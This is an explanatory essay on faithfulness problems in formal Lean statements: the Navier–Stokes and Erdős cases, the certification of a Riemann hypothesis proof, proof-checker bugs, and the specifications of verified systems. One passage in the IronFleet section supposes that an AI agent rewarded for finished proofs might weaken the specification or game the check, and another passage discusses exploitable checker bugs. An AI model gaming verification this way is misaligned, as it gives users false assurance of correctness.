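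Thus the error rate after careful review by specialists was at least 22%. The statements were also mostly easy cases, because the team rated 207 papers by how hard their main theorems would be to state and began with the easiest. The team fixed the errors before publishing and has found no more since. By 2 October, AI provers had proved 40 of the 50 statements. The AI audits took little effort compared with ten months of expert work, so the 22% rate is a better measure of human review alone than of the best review now available.

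Browning and colleagues also report figures for Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of mostly open problems in Lean. As of October, it had 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had accepted 511 fixes for misformalizations. The ratio, 14%, is only a rough guide to the share of statements that were misformalized, because a fix can cover several statements or be one of several for the same statement.

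### How much there is to read

Stating Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line of Lean because Mathlib already has whole numbers and powers. If a theorem uses concepts that Mathlib lacks, its readers also have to check the new definitions. Browning and colleagues rated 207 papers for difficulty. They gave 130 of them a 3 or higher out of 5 and formalized only three of those. In areas such as symplectic geometry, stating current theorems often requires building the basic theory first. Test designers tend to avoid such theorems. Problems for lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, for example, should need at most about a page of definitions beyond Mathlib.

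Stating the Hodge conjecture in Lean takes far more than a page. The conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, asks which features of a complex geometric shape come from smaller shapes defined by polynomial equations. Stating it requires the cycle class map, which assigns to each smaller shape a class describing its position in the larger one. Mathlib doesn't have this map. In November 2026, a proposed Lean statement for Formal Conjectures depended on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. A mistake in any definition in that code could change what the formal statement means.

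The classification of finite simple groups is bigger still. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as primes are of whole numbers. The theorem is that each one belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The informal proof runs to over ten thousand pages, and the company Axiom recently announced a formal one. Axiom's statement of the theorem is in Tau Ceti, a library of Lean code that AI systems write. The file containing it imports over 250,000 lines. Buzzard counts about 5,600 of them as essential because they hold the relevant definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. He has not met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully.

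The 5,600 lines are only about 2% of the total, and a program can largely separate them from the rest. Qiu and colleagues report that in a project on Brownian motion, a tool called Lean Compass reduced 227 definitions and theorems connected with the main result to 14 that a person still needs to read and check for meaning.

AI reviewers can do part of the reading. Qiu and colleagues gave six models the statements in their collection along with the definitions behind them, and the best, GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed with the reference labels 83% of the time. Venturim and colleagues compared two models with about the same overall accuracy. When Gemini 3.8 Flash reported that a paper's result had a faithful and fully proved Lean version, it was wrong 18% of the time. GPT-6 Sol was never wrong when it reported this, but it recognized only about half of the results that had such a version. The second kind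 of reviewer is safer, because its mistakes create extra work but do not let a bad statement through.

### A successful proof as evidence

Nobody has checked the definitions behind the classification, so Buzzard writes that Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A proof rules out every misformalization that would make the statement false, but it can't rule out an unfaithful statement that happens to be true.

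How much this helps depends on how often mistakes make a statement false. Suppose a prover can prove every true statement in a collection, and let f be the share of statements that are faithful and u the share that are unfaithful but true. Among the statements with proofs, the unfaithful share is

u / (f + u).

Few of the faulty statements in miniF2F were unprovable, so removing those would lower the faulty share only from 38% to 36%. A proof there is therefore almost no evidence of faithfulness. In ProofNet, about half of the unfaithful statements were false, so requiring proofs would lower the unfaithful share from 56% to 38%, which is still high.

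The classification is a much more favourable case, because almost any error in the definitions of the sporadic groups would make the theorem false. If the definition of the Monster, the largest of these groups, mistakenly described some other group, the real Monster would still be a finite simple group but would be missing from the list, and Axiom's system could not have proved that the list is complete. The same applies to each of the other 25. The proof is therefore, in effect, a check on all 26 definitions, and probably a more reliable one than a tired human reader could make.

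The proof is much weaker evidence against definitions that are too loose. If the definition of one of the infinite families were so loose that every finite simple group satisfied it, the theorem would be true but nearly trivial. A proof that is far too short would be one sign of this. Another check is to prove that every group on the list is simple, which would expose a family that included groups that aren't simple. Eric Wieser, one of the developers on the Lean forum, similarly suggests formalizing known partial results alongside an open problem, because AI systems will probably prove those first and expose mistakes in the definitions.

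It also matters that mathematicians already knew that the classification was true and very hard to prove. When a prover succeeds on an open problem, it may have solved the problem, or the formal version may be easier than the real one. Until recently the second explanation was usually more likely, especially for a famous problem. AI systems have now solved enough open problems that a proof is weaker evidence of a bad formal statement than it used to be, but someone still has to rule that out.

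### The Navier–Stokes problem

Another Millennium Prize Problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can break down. At the end of 2025, claims spread online that a Lean proof was coming. In *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (Freeman, 2026), a thread on the Lean forum, community members examined the formal statement of the problem that the proof was reportedly going to use, which came from a public collection of Lean statements of the Millennium problems.

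The statement had two branches, one for smooth solutions that last forever and one for breakdown, and a solver had to prove one of them. Tomas Skrivan, a member of the forum, noticed that the first branch was impossible. The code recorded how long a solution lasts as a real number T and then required T to equal infinity, which no real number does. Mirek Olšák, another member, proved in a few lines that the branch was impossible, and Lean accepted the proof.

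The second branch failed for a different reason. The region of space that the fluid occupies had a default value, and whoever wrote the code seems to have thought this meant it could not be changed. In Lean, a default applies only when the user gives no other value. Olšák took a solution that was supposed to break down at time T, replaced its region with the empty set, and extended its lifetime to T + 1. An empty region has no points where the equations could fail, so the solution did not break down at T.

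Olšák had therefore refuted both branches, which meant that the formal version could not be faithful. In the Clay Institute's wording, breakdown may involve an outside force acting on the fluid, and that force can be zero. If smooth solutions do not always exist without a force, that failure counts as a breakdown, so at least one branch of the real problem must hold.

Skrivan then posted his own version, and it had a gap too. In the real problem, the fluid is incompressible from the start, but his draft did not require this of the initial velocity. It required incompressibility only at later times, along with a smooth flow from time zero. Take the initial velocity

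v₀(x) = −x · exp(−|x|²),

where x is a point in three-dimensional space. It is smooth, it dies away quickly at large distances, and all of the fluid moves towards the origin, which an incompressible fluid cannot do. No smooth incompressible flow can start this way, so anyone could have "proved" breakdown from the draft with this example. Skrivan himself was unsure about two other details. He went back to the Clay Institute's text and, later that day, submitted its four official variants to Formal Conjectures as separate statements.

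Several people in the thread acknowledged how often this happens. Yaël Dillies, who reviews submissions to Formal Conjectures, admitted approving wrong statements the week before. Elliot Glazer called it irresponsible that the original collection had rated one of its own Navier–Stokes statements 5 out of 5 for completeness. Jason Rute worried less about the Millennium problems, where the community would quickly scrutinize any claimed solution, than about the little theorems that get no such attention.

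By October 2026, OpenAI had announced solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations that break down in finite time, with a Lean formalization. Avigad and colleagues write that there now seems to be little doubt that the result is correct, even though they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. When people can't follow the informal proof, they have to rely mostly on the formal statement, so an error in it like the empty region would matter a great deal.

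### Erdős problem 124

In the second disputed case, the slip was in the informal source. The mathematician Paul Erdős asked about whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, all different and at least 3, for which

1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these numbers, with each power of each number used at most once.

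In late 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, on the version in Formal Conjectures, and it found a proof. The problem turned out to be easy because this version allows the power d⁰ = 1. To see why, put all the powers of all the numbers in increasing order, and let N be any entry after the first. For each d, let dᵉ be its first power that does not come before N on the list, so that dᵉ is at least N. The earlier powers of d add up to

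1 + d + … + dᵉ⁻¹ = (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (N − 1)/(d − 1).

Because of the condition on the fractions, adding this up over all the d's gives at least N − 1. So each entry is at most one plus the sum of the entries before it. By Brown's criterion, a standard result, every positive whole number is a sum of entries.

Specialists had a harder question in mind. In a 1996 paper, Erdős, Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Li conjectured that the sums still reach every large number if the 1s and any fixed number of further small powers are left out, as long as the d's have no common factor. Aristotle's proof does not work for this version because it needs the 1s. Erdős restated the problem in later papers without the condition on common factors, and it is unclear whether he meant to allow the 1s. The Lean statement followed its source in allowing them, which made the problem easy. Comparing the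 Lean with the text would therefore not have caught the mistake, because catching it required knowing what the problem was supposed to be.

Even the best journals often print theorems with missing conditions. In 7 of the 50 *Annals* papers, Browning and colleagues found that the printed theorem was false without an assumption, usually a trivial one, that the paper had left out. One theorem bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ for a whole number ℓ. It fails when ℓ = 1, because log 1 is 0, so the theorem needs ℓ to be at least 2. When the intended meaning of a theorem was unclear, the team wrote to its authors. Nobody could ask Erdős about problem 124, because he died in 1996.

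## The Riemann hypothesis statement and how it was checked

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859, and number theorists agree on what it means. Mathlib had a formal statement of it years before there was a proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes the release as about 17 million lines of Lean with no human-readable paper. Anyone who wanted to know what Alpöge had proved had to read the formal statement.

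### Mathlib's definition

The hypothesis is about the zeta function, ζ, whose inputs and outputs are complex numbers. A complex number has the form x + iy, where i is the square root of −1 and x is the real part. When the real part of s is greater than 1,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

For other values of s this sum does not converge, but there is exactly one way to extend ζ to them that keeps it differentiable everywhere except at s = 1. The zeros of the extended function, the points where it equals 0, are closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians call the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on trivial because they are easy to find. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

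Mathlib's definition is one line of Lean. Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives it in full alongside his checks of the proof. Its parts, read from top to bottom, make one sentence:

| Lean | In words | If someone left it out |
|---|---|---|
| `∀ s : ℂ` | For every complex number s, | (needed to introduce s) |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if s is a zero of ζ | False: every number outside the exceptions would need real part 1/2 |
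| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not −2, −4, −6, … | False: −2 is a zero |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, | Still correct, by luck |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2. | (nothing left to prove) |

The n + 1 is there because Lean's natural numbers include 0, the convention that made Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem false. Using −2 * n instead would also exclude s = 0, which is harmless because ζ(0) = −1/2. Writing ℂ instead of ℕ would be a much worse mistake. Every complex number s equals −2(n + 1) for some complex n, so no s would meet the condition. The hypothesis would then be vacuously true and could be proved in a line or two.

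### The value at s = 1

At s = 1 the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so on paper ζ(1) has no value. But a Lean function must return something for every input, so `riemannZeta 1` is some complex number. Which one depends on how Mathlib constructs the function. According to Mathlib's *Definition of the Riemann zeta function*, the following holds for every s except 0:

ζ(s) = (Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s)) / (π^(−s/2) · Γ(s/2)).

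Here Λ₀ is a function that is differentiable everywhere, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. The term 1/(1 − s) makes ζ unbounded near s = 1. At s = 1, the term becomes 1/0, which Lean sets to 0, so it drops out. Lean therefore gives ζ(1) the value ½(γ − log 4π), or about −0.98, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant.

This number has no mathematical significance. If it were 0, s = 1 would count as a zero with real part 1, and the Lean version of the hypothesis would be false without the condition s ≠ 1. The definition would be correct without the condition only because Mathlib's construction happens to give a nonzero value there. With the condition, a reader doesn't need to know which value Lean gives at s = 1.

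### Testing the definition with theorems

Readers can more easily see that Lean's ζ is the right function from what people have since proved about it than from its definition. The familiar sum doesn't appear in the definition, because Mathlib constructs ζ from an integral that makes sense for all s. In the Lean forum thread *Riemann zeta*, David Loeffler (2023) announced that he had formalized the extension of ζ beyond where the sum converges in about 800 lines of Lean, which most readers will never go through.

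Two theorems in Mathlib are nearly enough to show that `riemannZeta` is the Riemann zeta function. The first states that `riemannZeta s` equals the sum of 1/n^s over the positive integers n whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and the second states that the function is differentiable everywhere except at s = 1. By a standard result in complex analysis, any two functions with both properties agree everywhere except possibly at s = 1, which the hypothesis excludes. There could still be a mistake in something more basic, such as Lean's complex numbers or its definition of a derivative, but then much other mathematics in Mathlib would go wrong too.

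The other theorems add nothing logically, but a number theorist recognizes them on sight, and each would expose particular wrong definitions.

Mathlib's proof that ζ(2) = π²/6 rules out some wrong definitions of ζ. If the sum had started at 1/2ˢ by mistake, the value would be π²/6 − 1. If someone had accidentally used Mathlib's "completed" zeta function, which includes extra factors, it would be π/6. But the proof checks only s = 2, so a definition that ignored the imaginary part of s would also pass.

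**The Euler product.** When the real part of s is greater than 1,

ζ(s) = ∏ 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ),

where p runs over all the primes. The right-hand side changes with the imaginary part of s, so the definition that ignored it would fail here. However, a definition that consisted of the sum and nothing else would pass, because the theorem only concerns values of s for which the sum converges.

**The functional equation.** This relates ζ on one side of the line with real part 1/2 to ζ on the other:

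ζ(1 − s) = 2 · cos(πs/2) · Γ(s) · ζ(s) / (2π)ˢ.

For s = 2, the right-hand side is 2 · (−1) · 1 · (π²/6) / (4π²), so ζ(−1) = −1/12. Lean assigns 0 to infinite sums that diverge, so the bare sum gives 0 instead.

Using the bare sum to state the hypothesis is a realistic mistake. Every number field, a kind of extension of the rational numbers, has its own zeta function, and the extended Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of all of them. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, a page of Formal Conjectures, explains why the collection omits that hypothesis. Mathlib so far defines these functions only by their sums, so in Lean they have spurious zeros wherever the sums diverge, and the obvious formal statement would be provably false. The maintainers are waiting for a better definition.

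**ζ has no zeros with real part 1 or more.** This theorem would fail if someone had defined ζ as the alternating sum 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − …, which equals (1 − 2^(1−s)) · ζ(s), according to MathWorld's *Riemann Hypothesis*. The first factor is 0 at s = 1 + 2πi/log 2, which has real part 1, so the sum has a zero that ζ lacks, and the "hypothesis" stated with it would be false. The theorem also covers s = 1, so it would fail if Lean's arbitrary value for ζ(1) were 0.

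By 2026, people were also using the definition for new research. *More than two thirds of the zeta zeros are simple* (August 2026) comes with Lean theorems that count zeros of Mathlib's ζ. Stray zeros in the definition could have made such theorems impossible to prove.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Formalizers had already used this kind of testing on much less familiar definitions. The Liquid Tensor Experiment began when the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. He had found it nearly impossible to keep all the objects in the proof in his head at once. About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists, led by Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, finished the Lean proof in July 2022.

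The theorem is that, for certain objects M and V,

Extⁱ(M, V) = 0 for every i ≥ 1.

The Ext groups measure, roughly, how many ways there are to assemble two algebraic objects into a larger one. The Lean statement takes only a few lines, but Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, note that it rests on several thousand definitions, most of them from Mathlib. If Ext were wrongly defined so that it always gave 0, the theorem would be trivially true. A team could do this on purpose or through a subtle mistake.

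The team joked about this after finishing, according to the Lean community blog's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment*, and then had to work out how to convince people, themselves included, that it hadn't happened. They added a folder of examples for mathematicians with little experience of Lean. For Ext, they did the first exercise in the textbook, which is to show that

Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) ≅ ℤ/n for every n ≠ 0,

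where ℤ/n is the whole numbers modulo n. For n = 2 the answer has two elements, so their Ext isn't always 0. The team also proved a "universal" property that determines Ext up to isomorphism once its degree-zero part is known. For the real numbers, they proved that any ordered field with the same completeness property is isomorphic to Lean's. The theorem also concerns p-Banach spaces, a variety of vector space, and for these they constructed an explicit example, so the theorem is not about an empty collection.

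Commelin and Topaz call this the duck test: if something looks, swims and quacks like a duck, it probably is one. They say that it gives evidence, not proof. Its big advantage is that the examples are far shorter than the definitions. But an isolated example catches only the mistakes that affect it. The uniqueness results for the real numbers, Ext and ζ are much more valuable because they rule out every alternative, including those nobody thought of. Whether safety work could copy this depends partly on whether its concepts have theorems that readers already believe.

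### The certification of November 2026

Buzzard published his four questions about Lean proofs on 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's release. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four for the new proof and certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

**The statement is right.** The communities pointed out that the statement was already in Mathlib and that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it carefully. Only this step concerns faithfulness, and people had done that work years earlier. Loeffler's extension of ζ dates from March 2023. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that includes a formal statement of the hypothesis. The paper appeared in a refereed journal in July 2025, more than a year before the proof.

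It is hard to think of a theorem with better conditions for checking a formal statement than the Riemann hypothesis. The statement takes one line, while the Hodge conjecture currently needs thousands of new lines before anyone can state it. The definitions used to state the Riemann hypothesis had been in use for years, and the main one came with theorems that determine it. Both Lean users and number theorists had read the statement, and the million-dollar prize gave everyone a reason to look for loopholes. *Quanta Magazine* and *Scientific American* covered the proof on the day of its release, so any remaining loophole would have been very public.

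**The library compiles.** Checking this for code on this scale takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, as he recounts on Xena, and he declined to make any claims about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, since AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. For the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the library within a day and obtained the same exported proof. Sutherland counted 175,187 files and no errors.

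**The code proves exactly that statement.** A theorem called `riemannHypothesis` could state anything, and a library of 17 million lines could contain a second definition with a familiar name. So the community wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and contains the statement without Alpöge's proof. Two independent tools, comparator and a comparison mode of the checker con-leche, confirmed that the theorem in his library is the same as the one in this file. Sutherland also verified that the 8,322 Mathlib files in his copy matched the official ones byte for byte, which rules out a tampered definition of ζ.

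**The proof is valid.** Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. The export is plain data, so malicious code in the original library could not interfere. The checker nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. Sutherland found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron that came with Lean at the time declined the proof because they didn't support one construction in it, so Sutherland used a newer con-leche.

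Because a computer does the last three steps, nobody has to repeat the human part when the proof changes. On 25 November, a group released a much shorter version, with about 76,000 lines in its compact edition, and Sutherland checked it against the same five statements as the original. One of the five is the generalized Riemann hypothesis. On Sutherland's page, this means the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to ζ. The hypothesis for the zeta functions of all number fields is still open. A reader who saw only the word "generalized" might think Alpöge had proved more than he did, even though every formal statement is right.

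On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a conventional manuscript, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo proposing a proof of another generalization. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it, and a group has since documented gaps in the argument. Alpöge's own attempt to write his proof out in ordinary language had run to more than 250,000 pages, but nobody had to read them to decide whether the theorem was true.

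### Bugs in proof checkers

Bugs that let a bad proof through call for different remedies from misformalizations.

In 2026, AI systems became good at finding checker bugs. On 22 July, Lean fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious program running alongside the kernel, so proofs that went through comparator were safe. Six days later, Lean fixed a more serious bug that worked even with comparator. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but Ramana Kumar, who had discovered it, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Using two checkers therefore protects well against accidents but less well against somebody who attacks both. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try this in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to.

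Joachim Breitner's answer was con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under his supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof shows everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that it can be interpreted as a collection of true claims about sets. A false theorem has no such interpretation, so con-leche cannot accept one, provided that set theory itself is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs. To guard against those, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, so the argument is slightly circular, though only an unlikely bug would make this matter.

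Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection. Even if all of them were flawless, they would correctly accept proofs of the extreme value theorem with its quantifiers swapped, or of the vacuous Riemann hypothesis with ℂ in place of ℕ. Extra checkers reduce the chance of accepting a bad proof because their bugs mostly differ, but they all check the same statement.

Con-leche's consistency theorem is also a formal specification, so somebody has to read it and decide whether having a model in set theory is what people want from a proof checker. De Moura writes that one aim of the even simpler kernels now in development is to make their specifications easier to validate.

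## Specifications of verified software

Con-leche's consistency theorem is a fairly simple program specification, because a proof checker only has to read a file and accept or reject it. Most programs also have to deal with networks, disks and people. Their specifications can be as exact as any theorem, but whether they are right depends on where the programs run and what people want from them.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

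Suppose somebody wants a verified program that sorts lists of numbers, and writes this specification in Lean:

`∀ l : List ℕ, (sort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)`

Suppose a specification of `sort` requires only that, for every list l of natural numbers, no entry of `sort l` is larger than a later entry. A program that ignores its input and returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no entries in the wrong order. The proof takes one line. The specification is too weak because it doesn't require the output to be a rearrangement of the input.

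Some obvious repairs are still too weak. If the output only has to be as long as the input, the program can return a row of zeros. If it only has to contain the same numbers, the program can turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. Both conditions together still allow 1, 1, 3. What works is to require that each number occurs equally often in the input and the output, which Lean expresses with `Perm`, for permutation:

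`∀ l : List ℕ, (sort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort l).Perm l`

Every list of numbers has exactly one sorted rearrangement, so requiring a program to return it fully determines the output, much as two theorems in Mathlib determine the zeta function. This specification does not limit running time. A program that tries every possible order until it finds a sorted one also satisfies it, and 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. If the program sorts employee records by salary, the specification allows two people with the same salary to come out in either order, which some users will care about.

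A true theorem about a program can be useless because its requirements are weak or its conditions are impossible. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a post from the company Runtime Verification, describes another case, in which the theorem states a rule that holds only because the program never reaches a situation where the rule would matter.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

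Sorting is about as close to mathematics as software gets. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines programs that run in much messier environments. In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data so that the service survives if one fails. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are notoriously hard to program correctly. The three systems studied, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, were research prototypes of 20,000 to 54,000 lines, each with machine-checked proofs.

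The researchers found 16 bugs in more than eight months of searching. They read the code and specifications for hidden assumptions. They also tested the servers with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program awkward or random input. Their fuzzer simulated problems that can occur on real networks and disks, such as duplicate messages, half-finished writes and temporary errors. They checked each system for bugs they had found in the others and for known bugs from unverified systems.

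| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A server could carry out one request twice and still pass verification |
| Unverified code linking the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that each request arrives in one piece, and crashed when one did not |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
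| Verified protocols | 0 | |

None of the bugs was a faulty proof, but the tool bugs were potentially more serious. IronFleet's package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed. The build tool missed the crash message and reported that every program had passed, even one that asserted something false. Unlike the proof-checker bugs of 2026, this bug did not involve the part of the software that reasons about proofs.

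One of the two specification bugs was in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and clients resend messages they think are lost. If the message is "add 1 to the counter", the server should act on it only once. IronFleet's server did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this protection, and the altered server still passed verification. They also proved in Dafny, the language of IronFleet's proofs, that the specification allowed a counter to reach any value after a single operation.

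IronFleet's developers accepted all of this but did not consider it a bug. They had aimed for linearizability, a standard notion of consistency that, as they understood it, does not require acting on each request exactly once. An application could filter out the duplicates itself. Fonseca and colleagues replied that applications generally expect the exactly-once guarantee, and the developers added a comment to the code to make the limit clear. Nobody disputed what the formal statement meant, and linearizability has a published definition. The two groups of specialists still disagreed about whether the specification was faithful, a kind of disagreement that does not arise over Buzzard's zeros.

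The other specification bug, in Chapar, was a simple mistake. In a test program, one user uploads a photo and then posts "Uploaded". A second user who sees the post should also be able to see the photo. The test was supposed to check for the photo, but it checked for the post, inside a branch that runs only if the post reads "Uploaded", so the check could never fail.

Both specifications were too weak, but neither did any actual damage, because the servers behaved correctly anyway. Fonseca and colleagues explain this by redundancy. A verified component fails only if somebody makes a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the tools lets it through. If b is the chance that the code has a certain bug, and m is the chance that verification misses a bug of that kind, the chance that users run into it is

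b × m.

For IronFleet's duplicate requests, m was 1, but the code did not have the bug. A misformalized theorem has no similar safeguard, because the statement is the result people use.

The protection depends on programmers who know what they want and build it even where the specification doesn't require it, as IronFleet's developers did. An AI agent that rewrites a program until the proof goes through might not do this, and could produce the equivalent of the empty list. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for finished proofs also has an incentive to weaken the statement. If one agent writes the program, the specification and the proof, b and m are no longer separate safeguards.

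Either 2 or 13 of the 16 bugs count as specification errors, depending on the definition. Fonseca and colleagues include assumptions about the environment in a specification, so the higher count includes all 11 bugs in the linking code, which were mismatches between the verified program's assumptions and what happened. For example, Verdi's recovery code assumed that every entry in its log was complete, but a server that crashes while writing can leave an incomplete entry. Another of the 11 bugs crashed a function that came from verified code. The function gave the right answer, but its memory use grew with the number of requests another server had missed, and it ran out of memory at about 500,000. The proofs did not cover memory use. Failures like these are the extra risk that Kang and Kim described for deployed systems.

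Verification did seem to help where people applied it. The researchers found 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. They warn against comparing this directly with the zero in the table, because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users. Three systems and 16 bugs are also too few to estimate an error rate.

The study includes a test for weak specifications that doesn't require anyone to read them. A program disables randomly chosen parts of the verified code and runs the verifier again. If the code still passes, the specification may be missing something. On three of IronFleet's functions, the program needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to disable the protection against duplicates without failing verification. It would find the gap in the sorting specification almost immediately.

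### Testing a verified zlib

Testing in 2026 found a similar pattern in software that AI systems wrote and verified. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, together with proofs that it works. One of the main theorems is that for any data x smaller than a gigabyte, and any compression level,

decompress(compress(x)) = x.

The requirement that decompressing compressed data returns the original is an exact statement of something users certainly want. It is too weak on its own, because a compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it. Lean-zip's proofs therefore also deal with the compression format, including its Huffman codes and checksums.

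kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified, and gave it a weekend and a set of bug-finding tools. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modelled on past attacks against zlib. In more than 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code.

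It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. Arithmetic on a 64-bit computer starts again from 0 at 2⁶⁴, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes reserved only 23, and the program then read far more than that into the space. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this bug, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. This code used the size stated in the file without checking it, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

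The fuzzing test is better evidence for Lean as a programming language than for lean-zip's theorems. These fuzzers detect crashes and memory errors, so they could have missed a decompressor that returned wrong data without crashing. Lean's design already prevents most memory errors, regardless of what is proved about a program, and Claude itself credited Lean's type system. Older tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler, are more informative because the researchers were looking for wrong results. They found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 in CompCert. According to kirancodes.me, none of the CompCert bugs were in the verified optimization steps.

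### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Google's OSS-Fuzz project constantly runs fuzzers on open-source software. To take part, a library needs an entry point, which is a small test program that receives arbitrary data and passes it to the library. Any crash means there is a bug, but a fuzzer can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem to turn such tests into proofs. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 OSS-Fuzz libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property, which is roughly the following for each of 239 test programs P:

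for every input x under 64 MB, P ends normally when it runs on x in the machine model.

"Normally" means without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the developers put in the code). The machine model formally describes a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory.

The fuzz tests already contained a specification for each library, so nobody had to invent one. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site, describes the conversion from tests to formal specifications as automatic. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof, and the kernel of the Rocq proof assistant (formerly Coq) checked them. People need to read only the property, the machine model and the conversion, not the proofs. Since the property is the same apart from P, one careful reading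 covers all 239 theorems, but a mistake in the model could undermine every one of them. Anthropic is publishing some of the proofs and previously unpublished parts of the trusted code, and has invited others to verify the work.

The guarantee does not cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, or functions that no fuzz test reaches. It also does not cover whether the output is correct, except where an assertion checks it. A program that exits as soon as it starts meets the no-crash property, as does the sorting program that returns nothing. Claude had to fix bugs in some of the libraries first, so for those the guarantee presumably holds only for the repaired version.

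The property is therefore far too weak to describe what any of these libraries is for, though nobody claimed that it did. It was still strong enough to be useful. According to OpenNET, the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a security hole in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

Proving things about compiled code also removes some of the assumptions that caused trouble in 2017. Leip (2026) reports a similar proof for an x86 program in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* and explains that a proof about source code depends on the compiler being correct, while a proof about the compiled program does not. A statically linked program contains its own copy of the libraries it uses, so the proof covers them too. Nine of the 11 bugs in the linking code of the 2017 systems made servers crash or hang. A no-crash proof for the whole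 compiled program could have ruled out most of these nine, provided that the model of Linux allowed for requests arriving in pieces and files ending halfway through an entry.

The choice of processor still matters. Leip notes that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. A library compiled for an ordinary laptop has different machine code from the version that Claude verified, so the proof does not automatically apply to it.

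### Generic and program-specific properties

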